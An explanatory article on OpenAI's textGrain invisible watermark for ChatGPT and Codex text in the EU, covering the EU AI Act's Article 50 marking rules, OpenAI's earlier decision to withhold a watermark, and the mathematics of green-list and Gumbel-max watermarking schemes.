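# OpenAI's invisible watermark for ChatGPT text

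## What OpenAI announced, and what a text watermark is

textGrain is an invisible watermark for AI-written text. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the programming assistant Codex, announced it on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and said it would soon add the mark to text that the two products write for users in the European Union. Readers cannot see it. The mark is a slight statistical lean in the choice of words, and a program that holds the right secret number can test a passage for that lean.

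OpenAI acted because the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make generated text identifiable by machine. The company wrote in the announcement that text watermarking and detection "remain early technologies with significant limitations", and it did not present textGrain as fully meeting the requirement.

In a TechRadar opinion piece of 13 October, *ChatGPT's answers could soon contain invisible watermarks*, Graham Barlow explains to ordinary ChatGPT users what the watermark means for text they copy and share. Earlier in the year, Barlow had written about the marks Anthropic applies to text from its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's help page says they apply "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", which Barlow thought a bit of an overreaction to a European law. OpenAI limits the watermark in ChatGPT to the EU but offers it to software developers everywhere. Barlow concludes that American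 and British users "won't be affected at all", which is right about their own use of ChatGPT, but they may still come across watermarked text from other sources.

### What the watermark covers

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the plan. OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users on all plans "over the coming weeks". ChatGPT and Codex will not change outside the EU.

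In the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, the watermark is off by default. Since 5 October, API customers in any country have been able to switch it on for select models. A shop in Ohio whose customer-service bot runs on one of these models could be sending out watermarked text today if the developer has switched it on. OpenAI is also working with cloud partners, which offer its models through their own services, to add watermarking there within weeks.

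OpenAI wrote that the watermark will not be "a global default at launch" and that starting with one region gives the company "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes the technology site The Verge as reporting that the watermark was for EU users only "at first". Both phrases leave open a wider release, but OpenAI has given no date for one.

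Rijo points out that OpenAI named neither the models covered nor the criteria that make output "eligible". Accounts of the watermark's geographic scope also differ. Barlow writes of customers who live in the EU, while Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, describes text and code generated there. Someone who lives in France and uses ChatGPT on a trip to New York would be covered under Barlow's description but perhaps not under Bonk's. It is also unclear how much of Codex's output counts. Much of it is program code, which Bonk's headline includes, but OpenAI's wording, "ChatGPT and Codex text output", does not mention code.

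Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which makes the early headlines somewhat less convincing. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) suggested that the days of using ChatGPT for assignments and reports might be ending. A teacher in Lyon may well receive watermarked essays this winter, but has no way to check them for the watermark.

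### Where the rollout stands

In early December 2026, two months after the announcement, it is still unclear whether the watermark has reached any ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 21 September to 30 October include items as small as flashcards and a new way to pay in Vietnam, but no entry mentions a text watermark. This is weak evidence that it hasn't launched, because release notes tell people about features they can use, and nobody can see or switch off the watermark. Hamamoto, of the Japanese consultancy Timewell, checked again in early November while updating *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (2026), and could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. No later report seems to have settled the matter.

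AI systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the marking rule, according to Hamamoto, who took the deadline from Anthropic's statement and secondary summaries. That deadline has passed, so OpenAI had a strong reason to start watermarking by now. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT text in the EU already carries the mark, but does not confirm it.

In October, OpenAI also promised to release the technology as open source and to update its technical report "in the coming weeks". No textGrain code seems to be public yet, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has updated the report. The report, *textGrain: Entropy-calibrated watermarking for language model text*, has nine authors, including Xiang Li, Qi Long and Weijie Su, who with two other colleagues published a statistical theory of watermark detection in *The Annals of Statistics* in 2025. *TextSeal2*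 (2026), a paper on another watermarking method, cites the report as the companion to OpenAI's blog post. Within the month, outside researchers released *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), a paper on how best to test for the mark.

### How a pattern hides in ordinary words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. "Cottage" might be a single token, while "watermarking" might take three. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 200 tokens make roughly 150 words.

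Before each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and together these form the *next-token distribution*. If the text so far reads "For the weekend we rented a", the model might give "cottage" 40 per cent, "cabin" 30, "house" 20 and "boat" 10. (A real distribution covers many thousands of tokens, most with a probability close to zero.) The software then draws one token at random according to those odds, so it would pick "cottage" about four times in ten. This step is called *sampling*, and it is one reason ChatGPT can answer the same question in different words each time.

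The software adds a watermark during the draw. Normally it makes the draw with random numbers, which it then discards. To add a watermark, it calculates the numbers from a key and a context window. The *key* is a secret number that the text generator and the detector share. The *context window* here means the last few tokens before the one the model is about to choose. (Elsewhere in AI, the term means all the text a model can take in at once.) With a window of three tokens, the context window in the example is "we rented a".

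Suppose the key and the words "we rented a" together produce the values 0.31 for "cottage", 0.88 for "cabin", 0.12 for "house" and 0.64 for "boat". To anyone without the key, these look like random numbers between 0 and 1. The generator favours tokens with high values when it draws the next one, so with this key it picks "cabin" more than 30 per cent of the time. With another key, it might have favoured "house". Watermarks differ in how strongly they favour high-value tokens and in the rule they use to do so.

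The *detector* runs the same calculation. Given the sentence "For the weekend we rented a cabin", it combines the key with "we rented a", looks up the value for "cabin", gets 0.88, and moves to the next position. A simple detector would then average the values over the whole passage. Someone writing without the key has no reason to prefer words with high values, so the average should be near 0.5 for their text and higher for marked text. Hamamoto notes that in some designs a detector needs only the key and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and can work without the language model.

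One high value means nothing by itself. Hamamoto compares the watermark to a loaded die. A single six is no evidence that the die is loaded, but after fifty rolls the number of sixes starts to look wrong. Text generation involves many such rolls. Google DeepMind, which has a comparable system in its Gemini chatbot, says a single sentence can contain ten or more adjusted probabilities and a full page hundreds, according to The Decoder.

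The arithmetic for the simple averaging detector shows how much length buys. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29. If the values at different positions are independent, the average over *n* tokens has a standard deviation of 0.29 divided by the square root of *n*. For 200 tokens that is about 0.02, and an unmarked passage will average above 0.547 roughly once in a hundred times. For 20 tokens the same once-in-a-hundred line sits at 0.65. A gentle lean in word choice can clear the first line quite easily and will often miss the second. (These thresholds belong to the toy detector and are not textGrain's.)

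Wherever the threshold is set, the detector will make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is an unmarked passage that it reports as marked, such as a person's own essay whose words happen to line up with the key. A *false negative* is a marked passage that it misses, such as a two-line ChatGPT reply too short to give a clear average. Whoever runs the detector can choose how often false positives happen. For example, the detector in Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), the web demonstration of an earlier scheme, reports a p-value, which is the probability that text without the watermark would score at least as high as the passage. If the user counts everything with a p-value below 0.01 as watermarked, the *false positive rate* is 1 per cent, or about ten wrong reports for every thousand unmarked passages.

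OpenAI's published results use the same target of 1 per cent. The *detection rate* is the share of marked passages that the detector finds at a stated false positive rate. It means little without that false positive rate, because a detector that reported a watermark in every text would find every marked passage. Raising the detector's threshold protects innocent writers but lets more marked text through, and no setting eliminates both errors. For this reason, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's own mark as a way to determine the *likelihood* that Claude was involved in a text.

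The last concept is *entropy*, which measures how open the choice of the next token is. The formula multiplies each token's probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and flips the sign:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The entropy is about 1.85 bits for the four holiday rentals and zero if only one token is possible. Hamamoto's example of a nearly certain choice is the word after "Barack". If the model gives "Obama" a 99 per cent probability and a single alternative 1 per cent, the entropy is 0.08 bits, less than a twentieth of the holiday sentence's.

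A model can watermark its text only where it has a choice of words. Where several words would do equally well, it can favor some of them without readers noticing. After "Barack", it can hardly change the next word without writing nonsense. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for Shakespeare's most famous saying. The model should reply "To be, or not to be", and trying to watermark that answer makes no sense. The same applies to other quotations, lists of names and standard lines of code. Two texts of equal length can therefore contain very different amounts of evidence of a watermark.

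### Why the mark survives copy and paste

Barlow's article is about text that people copy and share, and copying does not affect this kind of mark. If someone pastes a ChatGPT answer into an email and changes the font, the words and their order stay the same. The detector therefore combines the same key with the same context windows and computes the same score. Retyping a printed copy by hand would give the same score too, as long as the typist made no mistakes.

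The watermark can also be detected in part of an answer, though a shorter passage makes the test less certain. The values at each position depend on the key and the few tokens just before it, so a paragraph copied from the middle of a long answer loses the evidence from only its first few tokens, whose context windows are cut off. Rewording weakens the evidence more, because each changed word introduces a value the generator did not favour and changes the context window for the next few positions.

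OpenAI says textGrain adds no visible marks or special characters, so a tool that strips odd characters from ChatGPT's answers won't remove anything the detector relies on. Hidden characters are a different kind of watermark, though they are what people often imagine when they hear of a hidden watermark in text. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as codes, has many kinds of blank space and many letters that look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". A program can hide a message by swapping one for another. *Invisible Entropy* (2025), a paper on watermarking low-entropy text, cites an older method of each kind. UniSpaCh, by Por, Wong and Chee, hides data in Unicode space characters, and the other method substitutes look-alike letters. These marks also usually survive copy and paste, but anyone who inspects the character codes can find them, and a simple find-and-replace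 or retyping the text removes them.

*Signed metadata* is separate from the content itself. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition of news organisations, device makers, online platforms and AI companies. It attaches a record to a file that states where the content came from, how someone created or edited it, and who signed that information. Hamamoto calls it an envelope on the file. Metadata can hold far more information than a bias in word choice can, and OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT images says that watermarks generally give less context than metadata. But metadata is also easy to lose. OpenAI says in a statement on its work with European AI rules that people can strip it out, uploads and downloads can drop it, and a change of format, a resize or a screenshot can break it.

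Metadata can be lost when content is copied, which is a weakness for images but makes it nearly useless for a chatbot's answers. People usually copy only the words of an answer, leaving no file to carry the metadata. OpenAI has put both C2PA metadata and an embedded watermark on its images across ChatGPT, Codex and the API since May 2026. Anthropic uses different methods for different types of content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes a pattern in the words for Claude's text and digital signatures for the media files Claude generates.

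The AI detectors that schools and publishers already know are *classifiers*, AI models trained on examples of human and machine writing to guess from a text's style which kind it is. They don't look for a watermark. Fairoze, Garg and Jha, who work on cryptographic watermarks, think this approach has an inherent problem. It relies on machine text having features that another machine can detect, while developers are working to make language models write more like humans. As they succeed, the classifiers' errors should grow. Fairoze and colleagues add that available detectors such as GPTZero have no guaranteed error rate. Hamamoto mentions that detectors also have a well-documented bias against people who write English as a second language.

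A watermark detector is more reliable here because it checks whether a text matches the key, not whether it sounds like a machine. If the key is secret and the values behave as random numbers should, stiff, textbook English written without ChatGPT is no more likely to match the key than a novelist's prose, and the designers can work out the chance of a match in advance.

A watermark requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, whereas anyone can run a classifier on any text and get an answer, reliable or not. OpenAI's detector finds only OpenAI's watermark, so it can't distinguish a person's writing from text generated by Claude, by a free model on somebody's laptop, or by ChatGPT before the marking began.

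## Why OpenAI held back a watermark until EU law required one

OpenAI had a working text watermark almost four years before it announced textGrain. In June 2022 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave to work on AI safety at the company, where a watermark for its language models became his main project. He described it in a lecture whose text went online in late November 2022, days before ChatGPT came out. By then the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a prototype that used a key to guide the sampling of each token. A few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

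Aaronson hoped the watermark would help against student plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda, and people who imitate someone's style to incriminate them. He also told the audience that having another AI paraphrase the text would defeat it. OpenAI raised much the same objection two years later.

### The classifier that OpenAI released instead

Soon after ChatGPT's release, teachers were asking for a way to recognise essays it had written. OpenAI released a classifier for them on 31 January 2023. In OpenAI's own evaluation on English texts, the classifier labelled 26 per cent of AI-written passages and 9 per cent of human-written ones as likely AI-written.

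If ChatGPT wrote 20 of a class's 100 essays, the classifier would, at those rates, flag about five of the 20 and about seven of the 80 that students wrote themselves. Most of the flagged students would therefore be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

The next day, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary promises on AI safety at the White House. One promise, which did not cover text, was to develop watermarks or other provenance systems for audio and visual content.

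### The tool that stayed in the drawer

On 4 August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It*, that the text watermark had been ready for about a year and that OpenAI's staff had argued over it for about two years. According to internal documents, it was 99.9 per cent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to use without the false positive rate and the length of text that counted as "enough", and it describes text that nobody had tried to disguise.

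The newspaper reported that in a survey OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But it also reported that when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

The condition about a rival matters because the first company to mark its text may lose customers to those that wait, a problem no company can solve alone. People often overstate in surveys what they would give up, so the real loss might have been much smaller, but a company would have to risk losing customers to find out.

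OpenAI responded on the day of the report by updating an earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. The company confirmed that it had a text watermark and called the method highly accurate, even against local changes such as some paraphrasing. But it worried that users could run the whole text through a translation program or have another AI model reword it, either of which would replace most of the tokens that carried the mark.

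In OpenAI's third example, the user asks ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then deletes all of them. If the context window is three tokens and the sentence about the holiday cabin has an asterisk after each word, the three tokens before "cabin" are an asterisk, "a" and another asterisk. The generator computes its values from those. Once the user has removed the asterisks, the three tokens are "we rented a", so the detector computes different values. The same happens at the other positions, and the detector finds no watermark in the resulting ordinary English. OpenAI concluded that bad actors could get around the mark trivially.

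The company's other published reason was that its research suggested a watermark could affect some groups more than others, and might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. This differs from the known bias of AI classifiers, which mistake such people's own writing for a machine's, because a watermark detector would correctly identify text that ChatGPT had written for them. For example, a Polish nurse in Dublin might work out what to tell a patient's family and have ChatGPT put it into fluent English, while an Irish colleague writes the same letter unaided. Only the Polish nurse's letter would carry the watermark, and a suspicious reader may think less of it although both nurses did the same thinking.

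How much each reason weighed inside OpenAI is hard to know. The public explanation did not mention the survey of users. But the company's record makes it difficult to believe that circumvention alone decided the matter, since in 2023 OpenAI had released a classifier that missed three-quarters of undisguised AI text. One difference is that the classifier stood apart from ChatGPT and left its answers alone, whereas a watermark goes into the product people pay for. (A kinder reading is that the classifier's failure had made OpenAI cautious about giving teachers another detector.)

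### What Article 50(2) requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, three days before the *Journal*'s story appeared, but its transparency rules would apply only two years later. Under Article 50(2), providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

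The article contains no definition of those four adjectives. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which it approved on 20 July, supply one for each:

- An *effective* solution can detect the provider's marks and so lets people tell the system's output from other content.
- A *reliable* one does so accurately under normal conditions, across the range of content the system produces.
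- A *robust* one stays accurate when conditions vary, including after "common alterations and adversarial attacks".
- *Interoperable* solutions work across different providers' systems and marking techniques.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines are the best indication of what regulators will look for.

Providers must mark AI-generated content, and the European Commission also expects them to give people who may come across it a way to detect the mark. A company that marked its text but kept the detector to itself would not comply.

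The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI. If a French insurer builds a claims assistant on OpenAI's API and offers it under its own brand, the insurer is the provider. It may rely on a mark that OpenAI's model adds, but remains responsible for it. This helps explain why OpenAI offers API customers a switch. The switch is also useful to providers outside the EU, because the Act applies to them if people use their system's output in the EU. If nobody has put a system on the EU market, incidental or unforeseeable use there does not by itself trigger the duty.

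Article 50(2) contains nothing about where the user lives. ChatGPT is sold in both Paris and Chicago, so on a literal reading even its answers in Chicago come from a system on the EU market. OpenAI's rollout fits a narrower reading, while Anthropic's worldwide marking, which struck Barlow as an overreaction, fits either.

The rule does not cover everything ChatGPT and Codex write. The Commission excludes source code and comments integral to it, very short outputs such as single words and image captions, messages sent only between machines, and the intermediate reasoning of an AI agent. So the law does not require OpenAI to mark the programs Codex writes, though it would normally cover a long explanation in English that Codex writes for its user.

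### The exception for editing, and who benefits from it

Article 50(2) does not apply when an AI system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. The Commission lists grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation as examples of exempt uses. Summaries need a mark, as does paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning beyond minor correction. The exemption applies to individual texts, so some of a chatbot's answers may need a mark while others do not.

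A provider has no duty to mark the nurse's letter if ChatGPT only corrected or translated it, which is close to what OpenAI's non-native speakers would need. But the provider can still choose to mark it, as CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out in a commentary on Claude's watermark. CREATe finds it reasonable, given the scale on which these systems work, not to separate text that Claude wrote from text it only helped with. Axios reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that a text may test positive even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it.

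The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) argues that the rule and the companies' compliance with it have opposite effects. Its complaint about emails is fair, but its complaint about articles confuses two duties. Article 50(4) requires organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to label it *visibly*, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An article that qualifies for that exemption needs no label for readers, but the company whose AI wrote it still had to add the invisible mark.

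The problem is smaller for proofreading than for translation because of how watermarking works. When a model returns someone's paragraph with two commas moved, it copies nearly every token, so it has few chances to choose between tokens and can leave almost no mark. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that the signal grows with the amount of text the tool rewrites, until a mostly human passage could be flagged. A translation is entirely new text with many open choices, so it can carry a strong mark even though the law doesn't require one. People writing in a second language are among those most likely to need a translation.

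A provider could try to turn off the watermark for exempt requests, but it would have to judge each request correctly, and someone who wanted unmarked text could disguise a request for an essay as a request to correct one. Marking everything is simpler, but it disadvantages people who only wanted help with their English.

### Deadlines, regulators and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the law, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus gave systems already on the market a grace period until 2 December, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that deadline. Text that an AI system generated before 2 August does not need to be marked retroactively.

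ChatGPT has been on the market since 2022, so OpenAI could use the extra four months. It made its announcement on 5 October, about eight weeks before that period ended. The grace period covers *systems*, however, and companies keep putting new models into old products. The guidelines' section on timing does not address whether a chatbot with a new model is still the old system. Anthropic made the distinction by model, and marks the output of those it launched in the EU after 2 August.

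National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, do most of the enforcement. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page from the European Commission, lists an exception for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Commission's AI Office handles those. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its underlying models, so it answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT, while the French insurer would normally answer to a national authority. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can file a complaint.

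The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, a level OpenAI passed long ago. Regulators must weigh the gravity and duration of a violation and whether it was intentional, so a company that marks its text imperfectly has little reason to expect the full amount.

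The law also removed much of the commercial reason for waiting. In OpenAI's survey, users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival had none. Article 50(2) also applies to rivals, and Anthropic wrote in August that it and several other major providers were adding text watermarks to comply with the Act. Europeans who leave ChatGPT over the watermark will therefore find it harder to avoid one by switching to another large chatbot. The law does less to address OpenAI's two published objections. Translation can still remove a watermark, and the exception for editing helps non-native speakers only if providers use it.

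### What the Code of Practice asks for text

Article 50(2) does not specify what companies should build. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

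Signatories must mark most content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The same applies to "containerised" text, meaning text in a file format that can hold metadata. "Free-form" text, such as an answer in a chat window, has nowhere to attach metadata, so the drafters accept a watermark alone.

Very short text is exempt, but free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, must carry a watermark. The drafters acknowledge that the mark is less reliable at that length than in very long text, so they let companies restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts until better methods become standard practice. OpenAI closely follows this allowance by giving access only to approved researchers and organisations.

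A day after the Code was published, OpenAI announced its support in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) and promised to comply with the requirements that apply to its products. The marks it listed as current work were all for images. It also asked that the Code, in practice, remain "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". OpenAI had an unreleased text watermark and had publicly listed ways to defeat it, so the request applied directly to its own work.

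OpenAI supports the code, but its post mentions signing only an earlier one on general-purpose AI. God of Prompt, a newsletter about AI tools, counts OpenAI among the newer code's almost 200 signatories. The newsletter is weak evidence of a legal commitment, but its claim is consistent with how OpenAI has set up its detector.

### Could OpenAI have used something other than a watermark?

On paper, the EU's AI Act lets OpenAI use a technique other than a watermark. Article 50(2) does not name a technique, and a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act) gives metadata, cryptographic proofs, logging and fingerprints as examples alongside watermarks. The European Commission says in its published answers about the Code that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Even companies that sign the Code may use another technique if they can prove to the authorities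 that it performs at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review.

The alternatives work poorly, though, when someone pastes a few paragraphs of ChatGPT's prose into an email. Any metadata stays with the original file. The Code's drafters considered classifiers, which they group under "forensic" detection, too immature to meet the legal standard, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports that view. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, notes that marking text with look-alike letters takes fewer resources than a statistical watermark, and that detecting them takes very few. But look-alike letters are easy to replace, and the Code requires a watermark to be difficult to separate from the content.

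Logging is the most serious alternative to a watermark. OpenAI could keep a copy or a fingerprint of every answer and check a submitted passage against the collection, without changing ChatGPT's choice of words. According to Mondaq's summary, the first draft of the Code let providers fall back on logging or fingerprinting where neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable, and gave text as the example. Under the final version, providers may still use logs as a supplement, but logs alone do not meet the requirements.

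The drafters cite privacy, cost and the difficulty of logging at scale as reasons for the change. A complete log of what a chatbot has written to hundreds of millions of people would put their privacy at risk, so the Code gives users control over what a provider logs and how long it keeps the record. As a result, a person who wanted to pass off AI text as their own could have the log deleted.

The Commission expects companies that don't sign the Code to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information. A company would find it even harder to argue that text watermarks are not "technically feasible". Under the guidelines, feasibility is objective and does not depend on one provider's resources, and Google and Anthropic were both using text watermarks by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had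 also called its own watermark highly accurate in a 2024 statement.

Article 50(2) requires AI-generated text to be marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as AI-generated, but it doesn't specify a watermark. In 2026, however, there was hardly any other accepted way for a general chatbot to comply. The Code leaves room for a better technique, which could change that.

### Does a mark that editing can erase satisfy the law?

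There is a good case that the watermark does not meet the Commission's definition of robustness, which covers ordinary changes as well as deliberate attacks. People often reword text, and Rijo reports that detection of textGrain falls to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words change. Goedecke argues that text watermarks are trivial to remove, and OpenAI said the same in 2024 about removal by determined users.

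The defence depends on the words "as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission writes that a provider need not use a solution that does not yet exist or that nobody can make work for the type of content. It takes the state of the art to mean accepted good practice, not necessarily the newest research. The approved Code describes the weakness of text watermarks but requires them anyway, with restricted detectors as the remedy, so it would be odd for the AI Office to fine a company for that weakness.

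The rules also set no numerical threshold for effectiveness. None of the Commission's four definitions includes a percentage, and the Portuguese law firm PLMJ notes in its summary of the Code that there is no specific quantitative metric for effectiveness. Neither OpenAI nor its critics can therefore point to a threshold that textGrain has met or missed.

Whether the mark should survive editing depends on how and why the text was changed. If someone checks a ChatGPT draft, throws out half and rewrites the rest, the result is largely their own work, and losing the mark does little harm. But if they run the draft through a rewording program to hide its origin, losing the mark defeats the purpose of the law. The detector can't distinguish these cases because it processes only the changed tokens. The Commission treats mixed human and AI text as synthetic content but doesn't say how much rewriting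 would make it count as human-written.

The defence looks stronger for now, provided that a company uses a watermark about as good as the best in general use. But providers must keep adapting their solutions as the technology improves. If a competitor showed that its watermark survived ordinary editing much better at a similar cost, OpenAI could no longer attribute textGrain's losses to the limits of what is feasible.

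## Earlier ways of marking text through word choice

By 2026, three methods had shaped the state of the art against which textGrain can be judged. Aaronson worked out the Gumbel-max scheme at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, researchers at the University of Maryland published the green list in January 2023, and Google DeepMind described a tournament between candidate words in 2024. Each method computes values from a key and a context window and favours tokens with high values, but they differ in how they do this and in their drawbacks. textGrain combines the randomness of the green list with Gumbel-max's faithfulness to the model's probabilities, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, so the older schemes explain much of OpenAI's design.

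### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) begins with a rule too strict for real use. Before each new token, the generator puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and may then write only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the split will pick a red token about half the time, so their chance of writing 16 tokens without a red one is 1 in 65,536.

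The strict rule fails wherever the text has only one sensible continuation. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model cannot write it.

The usable version gives green tokens a bonus and leaves the red ones available. A language model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The generator adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token before this conversion, which multiplies the token's weight by e^δ. If a green token had probability p, and all the green tokens together had probability P, its new probability is

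p′ = e^δ · p / (e^δ · P + 1 − P)

A red token's probability is divided by the same amount without the multiplication on top, so it shrinks.

In the earlier sentence about the holiday rental, "cottage" has a probability of 40 per cent, "cabin" 30, "house" 20 and "boat" 10. If "cabin" and "boat" are green and δ is 2, so that e^δ is about 7.4, "cabin" rises to 62 per cent and "boat" to 21, while "cottage" falls to 11 and "house" to 6. The bonus changes the probabilities much less when the model is nearly certain. If "Obama" has 99 per cent and is red, and the only alternative is green, "Obama" keeps 93 per cent.

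To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. If the passage has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count. In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the passage has 36 tokens, so about 9 would be green by chance, but 28 are. The standard deviation is about 2.6, so z is a little over 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. A detector that reports a watermark only when z exceeds 4 will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages.

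*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) lists four settings that define the scheme: the hash function, the width of the context window, the green share γ and the bonus δ. The size of the bonus strongly affects detection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model continue about 500 news articles by 200 tokens each, with half the vocabulary green. At a threshold of 4, the detector found 98.4 per cent of the texts when δ was 2 and 76.7 per cent when δ was 1.

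Most of the texts it missed had low entropy. In one, the model reproduced a player's quotation from a sports report almost word for word, and the passage scored −1.13, meaning it had fewer green tokens than expected by chance. Another, a hockey report that repeated a timestamp for several time zones, scored 2.40.

The scheme's main weakness is that it changes the model's probabilities, even when they are averaged over different keys. There are six ways to make two of the four holiday words green. Averaged over all six, with δ at 2, "cottage" drops from 40 per cent to about 37 and "boat" rises from 10 to about 12. The bonus raises a likely word's probability by a smaller proportion than an unlikely word's, so the model uses less likely words slightly more often than it otherwise would.

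A watermark is *distortion-free* if, averaged over all keys, every token keeps the probability the model gave it. The green list does not meet this condition. According to *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024), a strong green-list mark reduces text quality very little with the right settings. But a provider has to find those settings and keep checking them, since a larger bonus strengthens the signal and worsens the text.

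### Gumbel-max

Aaronson's scheme replaces the random numbers used to choose each token, without changing the tokens' probabilities. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* explains the easy case, in which several tokens are equally probable and the generator picks the one with the highest replacement number.

Tokens with unequal probabilities need a handicap. For each token v, the generator computes a value R_v between 0 and 1 from the key, the context window and the token itself. It then writes the token with the largest

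R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the probability the model gave that token. Raising a number below 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, and the power is greater for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1 per cent has its value raised to the hundredth power, which turns even 0.99 into 0.37.

Suppose the model has narrowed the choice to "cottage" at 70 per cent and "cabin" at 30 per cent, and the key gives them values of 0.5 and 0.9. The result for "cottage" is 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37, and the result for "cabin" is 0.9^(1/0.3), or about 0.70. The generator writes "cabin" because its result is higher, although it was the less likely word.

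The detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − R), where ln is the natural logarithm. "Cabin" scores −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. "Cottage" would have scored 0.7. Scores in unmarked text average 1, so a passage probably carries the mark if its total score is much higher than its number of tokens.

It is not obvious that a rule which let "cabin" beat a favourite can be distortion-free, but the proof takes only a few steps:

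- The values R are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that R^(1/p) falls below some number x is x^p.
- For one token to win at x, all the others must fall below x. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance of this is x^(1−p).
- The token's own result lands at x with a density of p · x^(p−1).
- The product of the last two is p, whatever x is. Summed over all x from 0 to 1, the token's chance of winning is therefore exactly p.

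Over many keys, "cottage" wins 70 per cent of the time and "cabin" 30. The key that favoured "cabin" is offset by other keys that favour "cottage". (The name comes from another way to write the same rule. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, adds −ln(−ln R), which follows a bell-like curve named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the maximum.)

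A token carries more signal when the choice was more open. If n tokens are equally likely, the chosen token is the one with the highest of n random values, and its average score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. That gives 1.5 for two tokens and 2.9 for ten. After "Barack", with "Obama" at 99 per cent, the average is only about 1.05, barely above that of unmarked text. Aaronson's analysis, as Lattimore summarises it, guarantees detection once the length reaches a multiple of one over the square of the average entropy, so text with half the entropy needs four times as many tokens for the same guarantee.

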